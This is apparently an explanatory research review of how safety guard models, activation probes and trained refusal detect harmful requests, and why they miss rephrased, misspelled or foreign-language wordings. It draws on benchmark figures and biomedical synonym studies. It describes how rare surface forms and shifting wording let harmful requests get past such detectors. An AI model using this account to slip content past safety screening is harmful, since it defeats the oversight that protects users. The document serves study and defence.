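# Do safety classifiers and probes capture concepts across their many surface forms?

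## What does it mean for a detector to capture a concept?

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, screen for requests for help with things like fraud or breaking into someone else's computer. They use detectors, systems that take in a text and decide whether it contains a given kind of content. Developers build most detectors by collecting texts, labeling each one harmful or harmless, and fitting a model to the labels. But people can express the same request in far more ways than any collection holds. They make typos, write in Tagalog, or use slang that appeared last month or a code that only two friends share. Researchers who process medical text have faced the same difficulty with the names of drugs and diseases, and their vocabulary for it is a good place to start.

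### One meaning, many wordings

Ibuprofen and Motrin are the same painkiller, but the two names look nothing alike. *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* (Kim and Kang, 2021) uses the pair to illustrate this problem for software that finds drug names in medical papers. The *Ibuprofen* entry in DeCS, a multilingual thesaurus of health terms, also lists Advil, Brufen, Nuprin and the chemical name alpha-Methyl-4-(2-methylpropyl)benzeneacetic Acid.

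The concept is the meaning that all these names share, and each name is one of its surface forms. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) organizes a very large merged thesaurus this way. Its *UMLS Glossary* defines a concept as a single meaning together with every name that expresses it "in any way, whether formal or casual, verbose or abbreviated". Deciding whether two names mean the same thing still takes judgement. NLM treats them as synonyms if it thinks the vast majority of experts would see no difference that matters, while DeCS lists Motrin and Advil as slightly narrower than ibuprofen.

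Now take a scam message that asks for bank details. It might look like any of these:

- "Your account has been suspended. Reply with your account number and PIN to restore access."
- "hi mum its me, new phone, can u send ur card number so i can pay this bill"
- "Ur acc is l0cked!! snd card n0 + c0de 2 unl0ck"
- "Su cuenta está bloqueada. Envíenos sus datos bancarios."

The first and the last share no words, and the second doesn't mention an account, but they are all surface forms of one concept. A person who recognised only the first would be bad at spotting scams.

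The scam is a harder case than the painkiller for two reasons. First, ibuprofen is defined by its chemical structure, whereas somebody has to decide what counts as a scam and write the decision down. Second, drug names are short, so an editor can at least try to list them, but nobody can list all the sentences someone could use to ask for a card number. Even for medical terms, Blair, Wang and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Quantifying the Impact and Extent of Undocumented Biomedical Synonymy* that thesauri lack more than 90% of the synonyms they are meant to hold. A few wordings of the scam will be very common, and many others will each be rare but together make up a real share of use.

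### How developers build detectors

A guard model is a second language model that runs beside the chatbot and labels its inputs and outputs. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built an early one, *Llama Guard*, at Meta. They wrote a policy with six categories of harm, took prompts from an existing collection, generated replies with another model, and had in-house experts label the resulting 13,997 prompt-reply pairs. Then they trained a language model to process a conversation together with the policy and output "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. The probability of that word serves as the detector's score. Some categories have few examples, with only 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm and 166 about guns and illegal weapons.

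Newer guard models train on much more data. *TRACE* (2026) lists 86,759 training samples for WildGuard and 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, split a written policy into fine categories, collected seed prompts for each, and had language models generate more from the seeds and from lists of keywords. Several models then voted on the labels. On a small reference set labelled by people, the vote reached an F1 above 0.9. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful texts that a detector catches, with precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Some synthetic data is hard to avoid because, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), examples in some categories are scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write. But the range of wordings then depends on what the generator produces. According to *HaloGuard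 1.0* (2026), a coarse instruction repeatedly yields a few typical cases, so coverage can be no finer than the list of categories. The Qwen Team also translated its data into 15 further languages, which adds new surface forms, but a native speaker might not choose the wordings that a translation system produces.

An activation probe is much smaller. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a classifier that takes those numbers as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations by a fixed set of weights, averages the results over the text, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. Training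 finds the weights that best separate the labelled examples. The probe adds little computation because the chatbot has to compute the activations anyway. The human labels came from cybersecurity experts, who curated both the short attack prompts and a set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe at the company Reflection AI for which a language model labelled over a million passages by answering a fixed set of policy questions. Passages where its answers did not converge on one verdict got no label and were also left out of the test, so the published scores exclude some of the least clear cases.

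In trained refusal, developers train the chatbot itself to decline, without a separate classifier. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the basic recipe, which mixes ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals. Making about 5% of the examples refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. A later stage of training uses preferences between answers. For NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers preferred a safe answer over an unsafe one when the prompt was harmful, and a helpful answer over a needless refusal when it was not. *RISA* (2026) traces how this stage shifted from human rankings of the model's outputs to methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles replaces human labels of harmful outputs. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe OpenAI's version in *From Hard Refusals to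 Safe-Completions* (2025), where a judge model checks training answers against a written specification for each category of harm.

A chatbot that refuses some requests is acting as an implicit detector, and it too can respond to wording. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 model answering a technical question in full, then refusing a second prompt that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious terms. This is a single example they chose, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It was part of OpenAI's case for changing its training method. For GPT-5, the company rewarded answers for being both safe and helpful, which relies less on sorting requests correctly.

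### Scores, thresholds and test sets

On a labelled test set, a detector's recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. If the detector outputs a score, both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which it flags a text. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either.

How a benchmark counts borderline verdicts can greatly change a guard model's ranking. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 models on the same 79,331 texts and found recall ranging from 16% to 84%, with a version of Qwen3Guard scoring highest. That model can label a text safe, unsafe or "controversial", and the benchmark counted controversial as unsafe. Had controversial counted as safe, the model's recall would have been 47% and it would have ranked tenth. The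 benchmark's precision figures imply that the model's false-positive rate is roughly 46% when controversial counts as unsafe and 7% when it counts as safe. The harmless texts all came from one collection and were identified as harmless by an automatic toxicity score, so the 46% figure is a poor guide to false alarms on everyday traffic. Even so, the model ranked first on recall mostly because it flagged so many texts.

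AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds, which avoids having to choose one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. AUROC is popular, but a detector with an excellent AUROC can still miss many harmful texts in use.

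Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts. Sixty of the harmful texts score above every harmless text. The other 40 score below the top 100 harmless texts but above the remaining 900. A random harmful text then outscores a random harmless one with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9, so AUROC is 0.96. To avoid annoying many customers, the operator sets the threshold so that only 10 harmless texts (1%) are flagged. At that threshold, the detector catches the 60 high-scoring harmful texts and misses the other 40, so recall is 60%. Recall would still be 60% if the operator accepted five times as many false alarms.

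Real detectors can have nearly the same AUROC but catch different shares of harmful requests. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe and five other detectors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. All six had an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.96. Recall ranged from 53% to 71% at a strict threshold, set beforehand to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set. Every detector therefore missed more than a quarter of the harmful requests at that threshold, despite its high AUROC.

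Each of these figures also depends on the test set, which is usually a held-back part of the training collection. The held-back texts come from the same source as the training texts and tend to share their phrasing. Out-of-distribution testing uses data that differ from the training data in source or kind. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained simple probes on public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. One of these, on the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classified 99.5% of held-back prompts correctly but detected only 42% of the prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts from another source. The drop was smaller for the probe of Alfano and colleagues. At its looser setting, it detected 93% of harmful passages in its own test set and 79% of isolated requests from outside it, although passages in long sessions and single requests are not quite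 comparable. Out-of-distribution tests are more informative about surface forms because they are more likely to contain wordings that the training data lacked.

### Recall by use and recall by form

Even with the threshold and the test set fixed, "the share of harmful texts caught" can mean two things when a concept has many forms. Suppose that it has N of them, that form i accounts for a share pᵢ of all the times people express the concept, and that the detector catches form i at a rate rᵢ. Recall by use weights each form by how often people use it:

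recall by use = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + p_N r_N

Recall by form counts every form once, however rare it is:

recall by form = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

Suppose a concept has 100 surface forms, and the 10 most common account for 90% of its uses. Suppose also that a detector catches those 10 forms 99% of the time and the other 90 forms 40% of the time.

| | Forms | Share of use | Catch rate | Adds to recall by use | Adds to recall by form |
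|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common forms | 10 | 90% | 99% | 0.891 | 0.099 |
| Rare forms | 90 | 10% | 40% | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Total | 100 | 100% | | 0.93 | 0.46 |

So the same detector scores 0.93 or 0.46, and both figures are correct. An operator can use the first to work out what share of this week's scam messages got through. It can also be used to predict next week's share and estimate total harm, as long as senders keep using the same mix of wordings. But it doesn't show that the rare forms, which make up a tenth of use, account for 87% of the misses.

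Recall by form matters when the mix of forms can change, and a detector gives some people a reason to change it. A scammer whose usual message stops working will try another. If half of all use moved to the rare forms, recall by use would fall from 0.93 to about 0.70 with the same detector. A sender who tries three different rare forms, each with an independent 40% chance of being caught, has a 94% chance of getting at least one through. Recall by form also matters for people who write in a minority language or dialect, because forms that are rare overall may be the only ones they use.

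Recall by form can be higher or lower than overall recall, depending on whether the missed forms are common. In *Development and application of the ocular immune-mediated inflammatory diseases ontology*, a study of patients' posts about eye disease, a search for the drug name "adalimumab" matched 7 posts. Adding the brand name "humira" raised the count to 218. A word list with only "adalimumab" therefore covers one of the two forms (50%) but only 3% of the posts.

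Ordinary benchmarks measure something close to recall by use, with the test set as a proxy for actual use. In the medical test sets that Kim and Kang examined, between 62% and 65% of the names had already appeared in the training data, so the reported recall mostly reflects familiar forms. Blair and colleagues avoided this by counting each distinct disease mention once, so that a few common diseases would not dominate. This is, in effect, recall by form. The method needs a rule for when two forms are distinct. NLM treats "Color" and "color" as two strings but one term, and "Hue" as another term for the same concept, so the count depends on whether one counts strings or terms. The method also needs a list of forms. Nobody has one for harmful requests, and the ways of estimating recall without a list rely on sampling.

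### Two ways to get a concept wrong

A detector can miss a new form of the concept, as when a scam filter catches the suspended-account message but lets the "hi mum" message through. It can also flag harmless text that shares the concept's vocabulary. For example, banks send warnings such as "We will never ask for your account number or PIN", which contain a scammer's key words but are meant to prevent scams.

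Developers know about the second failure and train against it with matched pairs, each made up of a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in similar form. How much a detector learns from a pair depends on how the two requests differ. The Qwen Team gives the example of pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" to keep the model from treating "make" as a sign of danger. That works for "make", but a detector that had learned only the word "bomb" would still classify both requests correctly. Each harmless prompt in *HaloGuard 1.0* is meant to resemble a particular kind of harmful request in topic, vocabulary or form and to differ from it only in intent. Harmless look-alikes stay difficult even after this kind of training. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments had harmless cybersecurity questions in its training data, but in testing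 it flagged 6.7% of such questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts. They regard some of this as acceptable, and in their scoring a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts 25 times as much as one on a look-alike.

A detector that has learned words instead of meaning both misses examples of the concept and flags text that only shares its vocabulary. Wang and colleagues' probes missed most of the harmful prompts from an unfamiliar source and also flagged between 40% and 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors. If the bank's warning scores above the "hi mum" message, any threshold low enough to catch the scam will flag the warning too.

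## How many names for a concept do expert lists miss?

Blair and colleagues estimated that medical thesauri lack more than 90% of their synonyms. They also removed names from a dictionary to see what programs could then no longer find. Medicine should be an easy case, because public bodies have paid staff for decades to compile the names of diseases and drugs. A list of harmful wordings would probably do worse.

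### What a missing name costs

The programs had to perform entity normalisation, which means mapping a name in a text to the identifier of the concept it refers to. This is harder than recognising that a phrase names a disease, which a program can often do from the surrounding words. Nothing in the phrase "Lou Gehrig's disease" shows that it means amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, so someone must have recorded the link or the program must have learned it elsewhere.

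Blair and colleagues used NLM's merged thesaurus to build a dictionary of 59,265 diseases and syndromes, with 127,431 names drawn from 14 vocabularies. They ran four programs, from a plain word search to one that learns from examples which names belong together, on abstracts in which experts had marked the diseases. Then they deleted every synonym, leaving one preferred name per disease, and ran the programs again. Without the synonyms, the programs found 23% to 38% fewer diseases. The learning program found 23% fewer on one set of abstracts and 31% fewer on the other, so learning helped a little at best. The synonyms didn't make the matches less accurate, as precision was slightly higher with them than without.

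To test whether a few popular synonyms accounted for all the recall and the rest were redundant, the team deleted random portions of the synonyms. Recall should fall in a straight line if each synonym is the only way to find some mention, and slowly at first if some synonyms are redundant. At most about a fifth of the synonyms for the diseases in question were redundant, and usually far fewer.

The results so far cover only names that the dictionary once held. To study names it never held, the researchers examined the errors made by MetaMap, a program that maps medical text to NLM's thesaurus. Missing synonyms explained 14% of its errors on one set of abstracts and 34% on the other, and the other three programs all made about half of these errors. Ambiguous names caused somewhat more errors (26% and 38%). The team considers the missing-synonym figures minimums, because an annotator has to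 recognise a name that a huge thesaurus lacks. They also scored only diseases that the dictionary contained under some name, so a disease missing altogether couldn't count as an error.

Both sets of abstracts come from the same 793 abstracts, but the second set is annotated more thoroughly, so the difference between 14% and 34% probably has more to do with the annotators than with the writing.

### Counting names that are on no list

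Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, and the method also works on lists. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* applies it to deaths at the hands of US police in 2015, comparing official death records with a news-media database. Neither list was complete, but the overlap between them can be used to estimate how many deaths both missed.

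Suppose two teams independently compile names for the same group of diseases. List A has 600 names, list B has 500, and 50 names are on both. This means 10% of the names on B (50 of 500) are also on A. If B is a fair sample of all existing names, A has about 10% of those too. Since A has 600 names, there are about 6,000 in all. The two lists together have 600 + 500 − 50 = 1,050 names, which leaves about 4,950 that neither team found.

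In general, if the lists have a and b names and share m, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / m

To see why, let p be the chance that a name is on A and q the chance that it is on B. On average, a = Np and b = Nq. If the lists are independent, a name is on both with chance pq, so m = Npq. Then a × b / m = (Np × Nq) / Npq = N.

The estimate depends heavily on m, which is usually the smallest of the three numbers and the easiest to get wrong. If 25 of the 50 shared names go unmatched because one team writes "tumour" and the other "tumor", the estimate doubles to 12,000.

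### Why the model needs easy and hard names

The derivation also gives every name the same chance of getting onto a list, which can't be right. Anyone compiling a list will think of "heart attack", but hardly anyone will come across an abbreviation that only one hospital uses.

Suppose there are 6,000 names, of which 1,000 are easy to find and 5,000 are hard. List A catches half of the easy names and 2% of the hard ones, for a total of 600. List B catches 40% of the easy names and 2% of the hard ones, for a total of 500. The lists are the same sizes as before, but now they share about 202 names, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 600 × 500 / 202, or about 1,500, a quarter of the true number. The estimate is too low because both teams are more likely to find the easy names, which increases the overlap between their lists.

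The compilers in this example never spoke to each other, but unequal chances of capture are enough to make lists overlap more than independent lists would. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* explains this for health registers. If one could tell the easy names from the hard ones, estimating each class separately would give the correct total. The easy names give 500 × 400 / 200 = 1,000, and the hard ones give 100 × 100 / 2 = 5,000. But the second estimate depends on only two shared names. With one shared name it would be 10,000, and with three about 3,300.

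Blair and colleagues' model is an elaborate version of this. It treats each pairing of a concept with a name as a species, and the compiler of a thesaurus as a collector who comes across each species at some average rate λ while reading and talking to people. The chance that the compiler meets a name at least once, and so records it, is 1 − e^(−λ). That is 95% for a name with λ = 3 and 2% for a name with λ = 0.02. A thesaurus shows only whether its compilers met a name, not how often, so one thesaurus isn't enough to tell whether a concept has few names or many that are hard to find. Blair and colleagues therefore fitted all the thesauri together, allowing ten classes of concept, four classes of name within each, and different rates for different thesauri. The fitting procedure infers the classes from the pattern of overlaps between thesauri. Because a concept with no recorded name is absent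 from the thesauri, the same model can also estimate how many concepts are missing.

### Most names turn out to be missing

The researchers applied the model to diseases, drugs, and ordinary English words. For the English words, they combined eight printed thesauri with WordNet, a digital thesaurus. The table's recorded averages for drugs and English are derived from the sizes of their datasets.

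| | Concepts missing | Synonyms missing | Recorded synonyms per concept | Estimated synonyms per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | about 60% | about 90% | 1.15 | 5.85 |
| Drugs | 95% | 99% | 0.6 | 3.18 |
| English words | 30% | 93% | about 20 | about 200 |

The drug figure is the most dramatic but the least relevant to surface forms, because most of the missing synonyms belong to substances that no thesaurus lists at all. It implies that a complete dictionary would hold about 2.5 million drugs and other active substances. For diseases, nearly half of the missing synonyms belong to unlisted diseases. Of every 100 disease synonyms, about 10 are on record and slightly more than 45 are unrecorded names for diseases that the thesauri already list. Roughly four out of five synonyms for listed diseases are therefore missing, and this is the relevant figure for a detector whose developers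 have named the concept and collected some examples of it.

For English, the team asked people to check whether the thesauri were missing real synonyms. They drew 300 words from Wikipedia that had no entry in any of the nine thesauri, such as "phenotype" and "unhealthily", and paid online workers to suggest synonyms. The workers produced 2,871 new pairs in a few hours for less than $500. Other workers then judged these pairs, mixed with known synonyms and random pairings. At a strict cut-off, 707 of the new pairs survived, including "phenotype" and "trait", and they covered 214 of the 300 words. The surviving pairs also appeared in similar contexts in Wikipedia text, scoring 3.65 on a similarity measure, compared with 4.62 for known synonyms and 0.62 for random pairs.

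The check shows that good synonyms are missing and easy to find, but it doesn't test the 93% figure. The words had no entries, so almost anything the workers suggested would be new, whereas in the model, 86% of the missing pairs belong to words that do have entries. The workers' verdicts also show how loosely near-synonyms are related. On average, they accepted only 67% of the known synonyms, although the researchers had picked pairs that are highly interchangeable in written English. When people reject a third of the best pairs in existing thesauri, it is hard to know what counts as a near-synonym in an estimate of 200 per word. This objection applies less to the disease figure, since names for a disease are supposed to mean the same thing and not just something similar.

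More thesauri of the usual kind would barely help. Under the model's assumptions, finding 90% of the missing English pairs would take about 2,000 more independently compiled dictionaries the size of WordNet. As in the earlier example with easy and hard names, each new compiler mostly finds the easy ones again. Blair and colleagues called instead for "living" databases that grow with the language.

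Wikidata, which volunteers edit continually, comes fairly close to that. In *BioELX*, Wang, Dima and colleagues (2026) matched Wikidata's entries to NLM's thesaurus and obtained 3,823,814 names in 597 languages for 537,848 medical concepts. Only 6.3% of these names are English, compared with 69.6% of the thesaurus names that other researchers had used to train an earlier multilingual model. NLM's entry for shortness of breath has no French name, and the earlier model matched the French word for it, "essoufflement", to "effleurage", a light massage, probably because the two words share a rare string of letters. The new names close many gaps like this one, but they average only about seven per concept across all languages. They come from page titles on sites such as the French Wikipedia, so they tend to add one formal name per language and are unlikely to contain many of the abbreviations,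 misspellings and slang within a language.

### What the overlap cannot settle

The simple formula's estimate is too low when some names are easier to find than others, but too high when the lists have different specialities. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes two lists of people that each mostly cover a different region. Medical vocabularies can be divided in a somewhat similar way. The sources for diseases include a cancer institute's thesaurus and a vocabulary of the words that patients use, and these two would probably share few names even if each were nearly complete in its own area.

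Suppose there are 2,000 names, half of them for cancers. List A has 50% of the cancer names and 10% of the others, and list B has 10% of the cancer names and 40% of the others. The lists again hold 600 and 500 names, and they share 90, so the formula gives about 3,300 names instead of 2,000.

The classes in the model can also correct for specialities, because a class may have a high rate in one thesaurus and a low rate in another. But no data on recorded names can confirm that the correction is right. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every estimate of this kind needs an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, and that models which fit the observed data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals.

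The first example shows how this happens. The observed counts are 550 names on A only, 450 on B only and 50 on both. The formula assumes that names on A are as likely to be on B as other names are. One could instead assume that their odds of being on B are three times those of other names, or a third.

| Odds of being on B, for names on A compared with other names | Names on neither list | Estimated total | Share on record |
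|---|---|---|---|
| One third as high | 1,650 | 2,700 | 39% |
| The same | 4,950 | 6,000 | 18% |
| Three times as high | 14,850 | 15,900 | 7% |

All three rows reproduce the observed counts exactly, so the counts give no reason to prefer one of them. A third list would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that dependence between two sources can only be assessed with at least one more. Blair and colleagues had between 9 and 14 lists. But adding lists doesn't remove the need for an assumption. With three lists, one can estimate the dependence within each pair but must still assume something about how all three depend on one another jointly. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against publishing any estimate if nobody can justify the assumption from knowledge of how the lists were produced.

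Blair and colleagues defend their model by noting that it reproduces the number of recorded synonyms per English word far better than simpler models do. But a good fit to recorded names can't settle how many names there are in total. They also argue that methods for counting unseen species tend to give totals that are too low. This is a fair point when some names are easier to find than others, but it is weaker when the lists have different specialities.

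The 90% figure is therefore uncertain, but the claim that most disease synonyms are unrecorded is more reliable. It would be false only if the study had overestimated the number of missing synonyms by a factor of about nine or more. An error that large is possible, but nothing in the study suggests it.

### How often people use the missing names

Even a correct count of missing names would not show how much they matter. Shakespeare's works contain 31,534 different words, and *Chebyshev polynomials, moment matching, and optimal estimation of the unseen* (2015) uses the same kind of estimate to put his full vocabulary at between 63,148 and 73,460. By that estimate, a dictionary of the words in his works would lack at least half of the words he knew but still cover every line he wrote.

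Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes how much could be discovered from how much will be. A program may contain a great many bugs, of which its users will meet only a few this year. How much will be discovered is also easier to estimate. Without extra assumptions, a sample supports predictions about further samples only up to some multiple of its own size, and that multiple grows with the logarithm of its size. The multiple for a sample of a million is only about twice that for a sample of a thousand. An estimate of how many names exist, or of what 2,000 more dictionaries would add, goes well beyond this limit and depends on the model's assumptions.

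The missing 90% of disease synonyms are probably much rarer than the recorded 10%, at least in journal abstracts, where writers have reasons to use standard terms. If the two groups were equally common there, MetaMap would fail on most of the synonyms in the text, and missing names would account for most of its errors. In the study of medical names, they accounted for 14% and 34%. Blair and colleagues say that a synonym's importance depends on how often people use it for the concept, and that measuring this would take an enormous collection of text.

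Researchers can also measure use by asking people to name things. Furnas, Landauer, Gomez and Dumais at Bell Laboratories did this to help untrained people find commands and files on a computer. They first reported the work in full in The Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). They asked typists and students to describe corrections to a text, university students to describe common objects, local homemakers to classify items for sale, and cooks to index recipes. Two people chose the same word for the same thing between 7% and 18% of the time, depending on the task. Someone who described the same kind of correction twice used the same verb in only 34% of cases. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) found that the chance of two people favouring the same term was below 20% in all five application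 areas they studied.

These figures give the recall of a word list. If a designer picks one name for each thing by intuition, a new user's word will match it 7% to 18% of the time. The most popular name would match 15% to 36% of the time, and the three most popular names together would match 37% to 67% of the time. Additional names help less. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, reports from the later study that even 20 names for a single command would catch only about 80% of what people say. Some of the missed words are ones that hardly anyone uses. In the descriptions of common objects, over 340 words occurred only once, and collecting more descriptions kept adding new ones.

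Experts showed no sign of being better than novices at guessing what words others would use. When cookery teachers indexed recipes for other experts, their words matched one another 11% of the time, while novices who wrote for novices matched 32% of the time. Each group had only four people, so the size of the difference means little. Agreement does rise once people talk to each other. In Brennan's experiments, pairs who had settled on a detailed description of an object often kept using it after a simpler word would have done, although people in different conversations chose the same term only about 10% of the time. A list drawn from one community's texts may cover that community's names for a concept well but miss the names another community uses.

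The Bell Laboratories simulations gave the imaginary computer only one word or short phrase to go on, which made its task harder than real life in one respect. Real requests are longer, which gives the reader more clues but also lets the writer vary the wording more. Brennan mentions a group of linguists who listed 7,000 ways to ask a database about programmers who work for department managers, using only common words and grammar. A list of phrases is very unlikely to cover that much variation, but people can usually understand longer descriptions. The Bell Laboratories team gave 25 people full descriptions of common objects, averaging about eight words, and they guessed the right object around 80% of the time without seeing a list of possible answers. They could combine the clues in a description, which programs that learn from context instead of a dictionary also try to do.

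## Do medical language models recognise names they were not trained on?

In a sentence like "doctors treated her for X", X is very likely an illness, however it is spelled. A model that learns from context could therefore recognise disease names that no list contains. Kim and Kang tested several models on such names and found that the models relied heavily on how a name looked, even when the rest of the sentence made the name's meaning obvious.

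### Sorting test names by what the model has seen

The models had to mark every phrase that names a disease, without identifying which disease it is. BioBERT, the best known of the models, had learned from general English and then from biomedical papers before Kim and Kang trained it on abstracts in which experts had marked the diseases. Its overall recall was 90.5% on NCBI-disease, one collection of abstracts, and 86.3% on the diseases in BC5CDR, another collection.

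To find out where the misses were, the researchers sorted the test names by what the training data contained. Let e be a name in the test set and c the identifier of its concept. Let E be the set of all names in the training data and C the set of all concepts there. There are three groups:

- Seen names: e ∈ E and c ∈ C.
- New names for known concepts: e ∉ E but c ∈ C.
- New concepts: e ∉ E and c ∉ C.

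Suppose the training abstracts use "heart attack" but never "myocardial infarction", and never mention gout. Then "heart attack" is a seen name, "myocardial infarction" is a new name for a known concept, and gout is a new concept. Differences in capitals and punctuation don't make a name new.

The table gives recall on the BC5CDR diseases. BERT is a similar model that had learned only from general text, and the two word lists involve no learning.

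| | Seen names | New names for known diseases | New diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test names | 62.3% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| List of training names | 96.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Same list plus thesaurus synonyms | 96.0% | 32.9% | 0% |
| BERT | 91.5% | 64.0% | 63.4% |
| BioBERT | 93.3% | 74.9% | 73.7% |

BioBERT does more than memorise, since it found about three quarters of the new names, but it found 93% of the seen ones. The thesaurus found only a third of the new names for known diseases, which fits the evidence that thesauri lack most synonyms. New names make up 38% of the test set but about 70% of BioBERT's misses. If all the names had been new, its recall would have been about 74% instead of 86%. Because seen names dominate the usual benchmarks, Kim and Kang conclude that overall scores overstate how well models generalise.

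Models recognised new names almost equally well whether the disease itself was known or new. The model only has to decide whether a phrase names some disease, so having seen the same disease under another name may not help much. Learning from biomedical papers helped mainly with new names, on which BioBERT beat BERT by more than ten points, compared with less than two on seen names.

### Why "COVID-19" was hard to recognise

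BioBERT predates the pandemic, so "COVID-19" was new to it. Kim and Kang collected 5,000 sentences containing the term and counted a mention as found if the phrase the model marked included the term. BioBERT found 45.7% of the mentions after training on NCBI-disease, but only 3.4% after training on BC5CDR. It failed even on phrases like "treatment of COVID-19 patients with hypoxia", where the context leaves little doubt that COVID-19 is a disease.

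To test whether the problem was the name or the sentences around it, the researchers replaced "COVID-19" with "COVID" and left everything else unchanged. Recall rose from 45.7% to 85.8% for the model trained on NCBI-disease and from 3.4% to 55.1% for the other model. The sentences had already contained enough information, but few disease names in the training data end in a hyphen and a number, as "COVID-19" does.

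BC5CDR also contains many chemicals with names like "MK-486", which may have taught the model that this pattern means a chemical. NCBI-disease contains a disease called "EA-2". When Kim and Kang changed that one name to "EA" in the training data, recall on "COVID-19" fell from 45.7% to 11.2%. When they instead replaced ten abbreviations in the training data with invented names such as "IST-5" and "CHF-113", recall rose from 45.7% to 56.6% with NCBI-disease and from 3.4% to 27.6% with BC5CDR. Using more data was less effective. A model trained on MedMentions, which has several times as many disease mentions as either of these collections, had a recall of only 12.7%.

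Kim and Kang identify two causes of errors on new names. One is unusual name patterns, and the other is that the models rely too much on how annotators labelled each word in the training data. In BC5CDR's training data, "encephalopathy" was always the first word of a disease name, so BioBERT failed to mark the whole of "acute encephalopathy". It also marked "inferior infarction" but missed the abbreviation right after it, "INF-MI", because "MI" had only appeared at the start of a name. Kim and Kang attribute 36 of 100 sampled errors on new names to this overreliance on training labels.

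Their remedy reduces how much the model learns from words whose label is easy to guess. For each word, they calculate b(k), the share of its occurrences in the training data that have label k. During training, they multiply the model's own probability p(k) by b(k) and rescale:

p̂(k) = p(k) b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) b(j)

Suppose there are only two labels, "disease" and "other", and a word has the label "disease" 95% of the time. If the model gives each label p = 0.5, the combined probability of "disease" is 0.95. When "disease" is correct, the training penalty is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, instead of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Learning that this word usually means a disease would therefore reduce the penalty very little, so the model has to use other clues. After training, the researchers drop b and use p alone.

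This helped only a little. On BC5CDR diseases, recall rose from 74.9% to 77.1% on new names for known diseases and from 73.7% to 74.7% on new diseases. Recall fell by about a point on names seen in training, and precision fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. Recall on "COVID-19" rose from 45.7% to 47.3%, much less than it did with ten invented names of the right shape. The new model also made some strange errors, such as marking "Loss of" as a disease.

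These models are old and very small compared with today's language models, which have also been trained on many mentions of "COVID-19". We can infer little about current systems from these results, but the test is still good.

### Training on sets of synonyms

Around 2020, researchers began to train models directly on lists of synonyms. The task was entity normalisation, which most of them call entity linking. The model turns each name into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. To identify a new name, the program finds the nearest dictionary name and returns its identifier. This works only if names for the same concept are close together, and spelling is a poor guide to whether two names share a concept. *Biomedical Entity Representations with Synonym Marginalization* (Sung, Jeon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "dystrophinopathy" and "bestrophinopathy",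 which look alike but are different diseases.

Their system, BioSyn, picks 20 candidate names from the dictionary for each name m in the training data. Some are similar in spelling and others have nearby vectors. Each candidate n has a similarity score S(n, m), which the system converts to a probability:

P(n | m) = exp S(n, m) / Σ exp S(n′, m)

The sum runs over all the candidates. Training then raises the total probability of the candidates that share m's identifier. If "motrin" has the candidates "ibuprofen" at 0.3, "advil" at 0.2 and wrong names totalling 0.5, training raises the combined 0.5 for "ibuprofen" and "advil". The model can move "motrin" closer to both synonyms instead of choosing one. BioSyn picks new candidates as the vectors change, so the wrong names become harder to distinguish from the right ones as the model improves.

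Liu, Shareghi and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations*, applied a similar idea to NLM's whole merged thesaurus. Their model, SapBERT, trained on 11.8 million pairs of names with the same meaning. It learns from triples made up of a starting name a, another name p for the same concept, and a name n for a different concept. If d is the distance between two vectors and λ a fixed margin, training uses only triples where

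d(a, p) ≥ d(a, n) + λ

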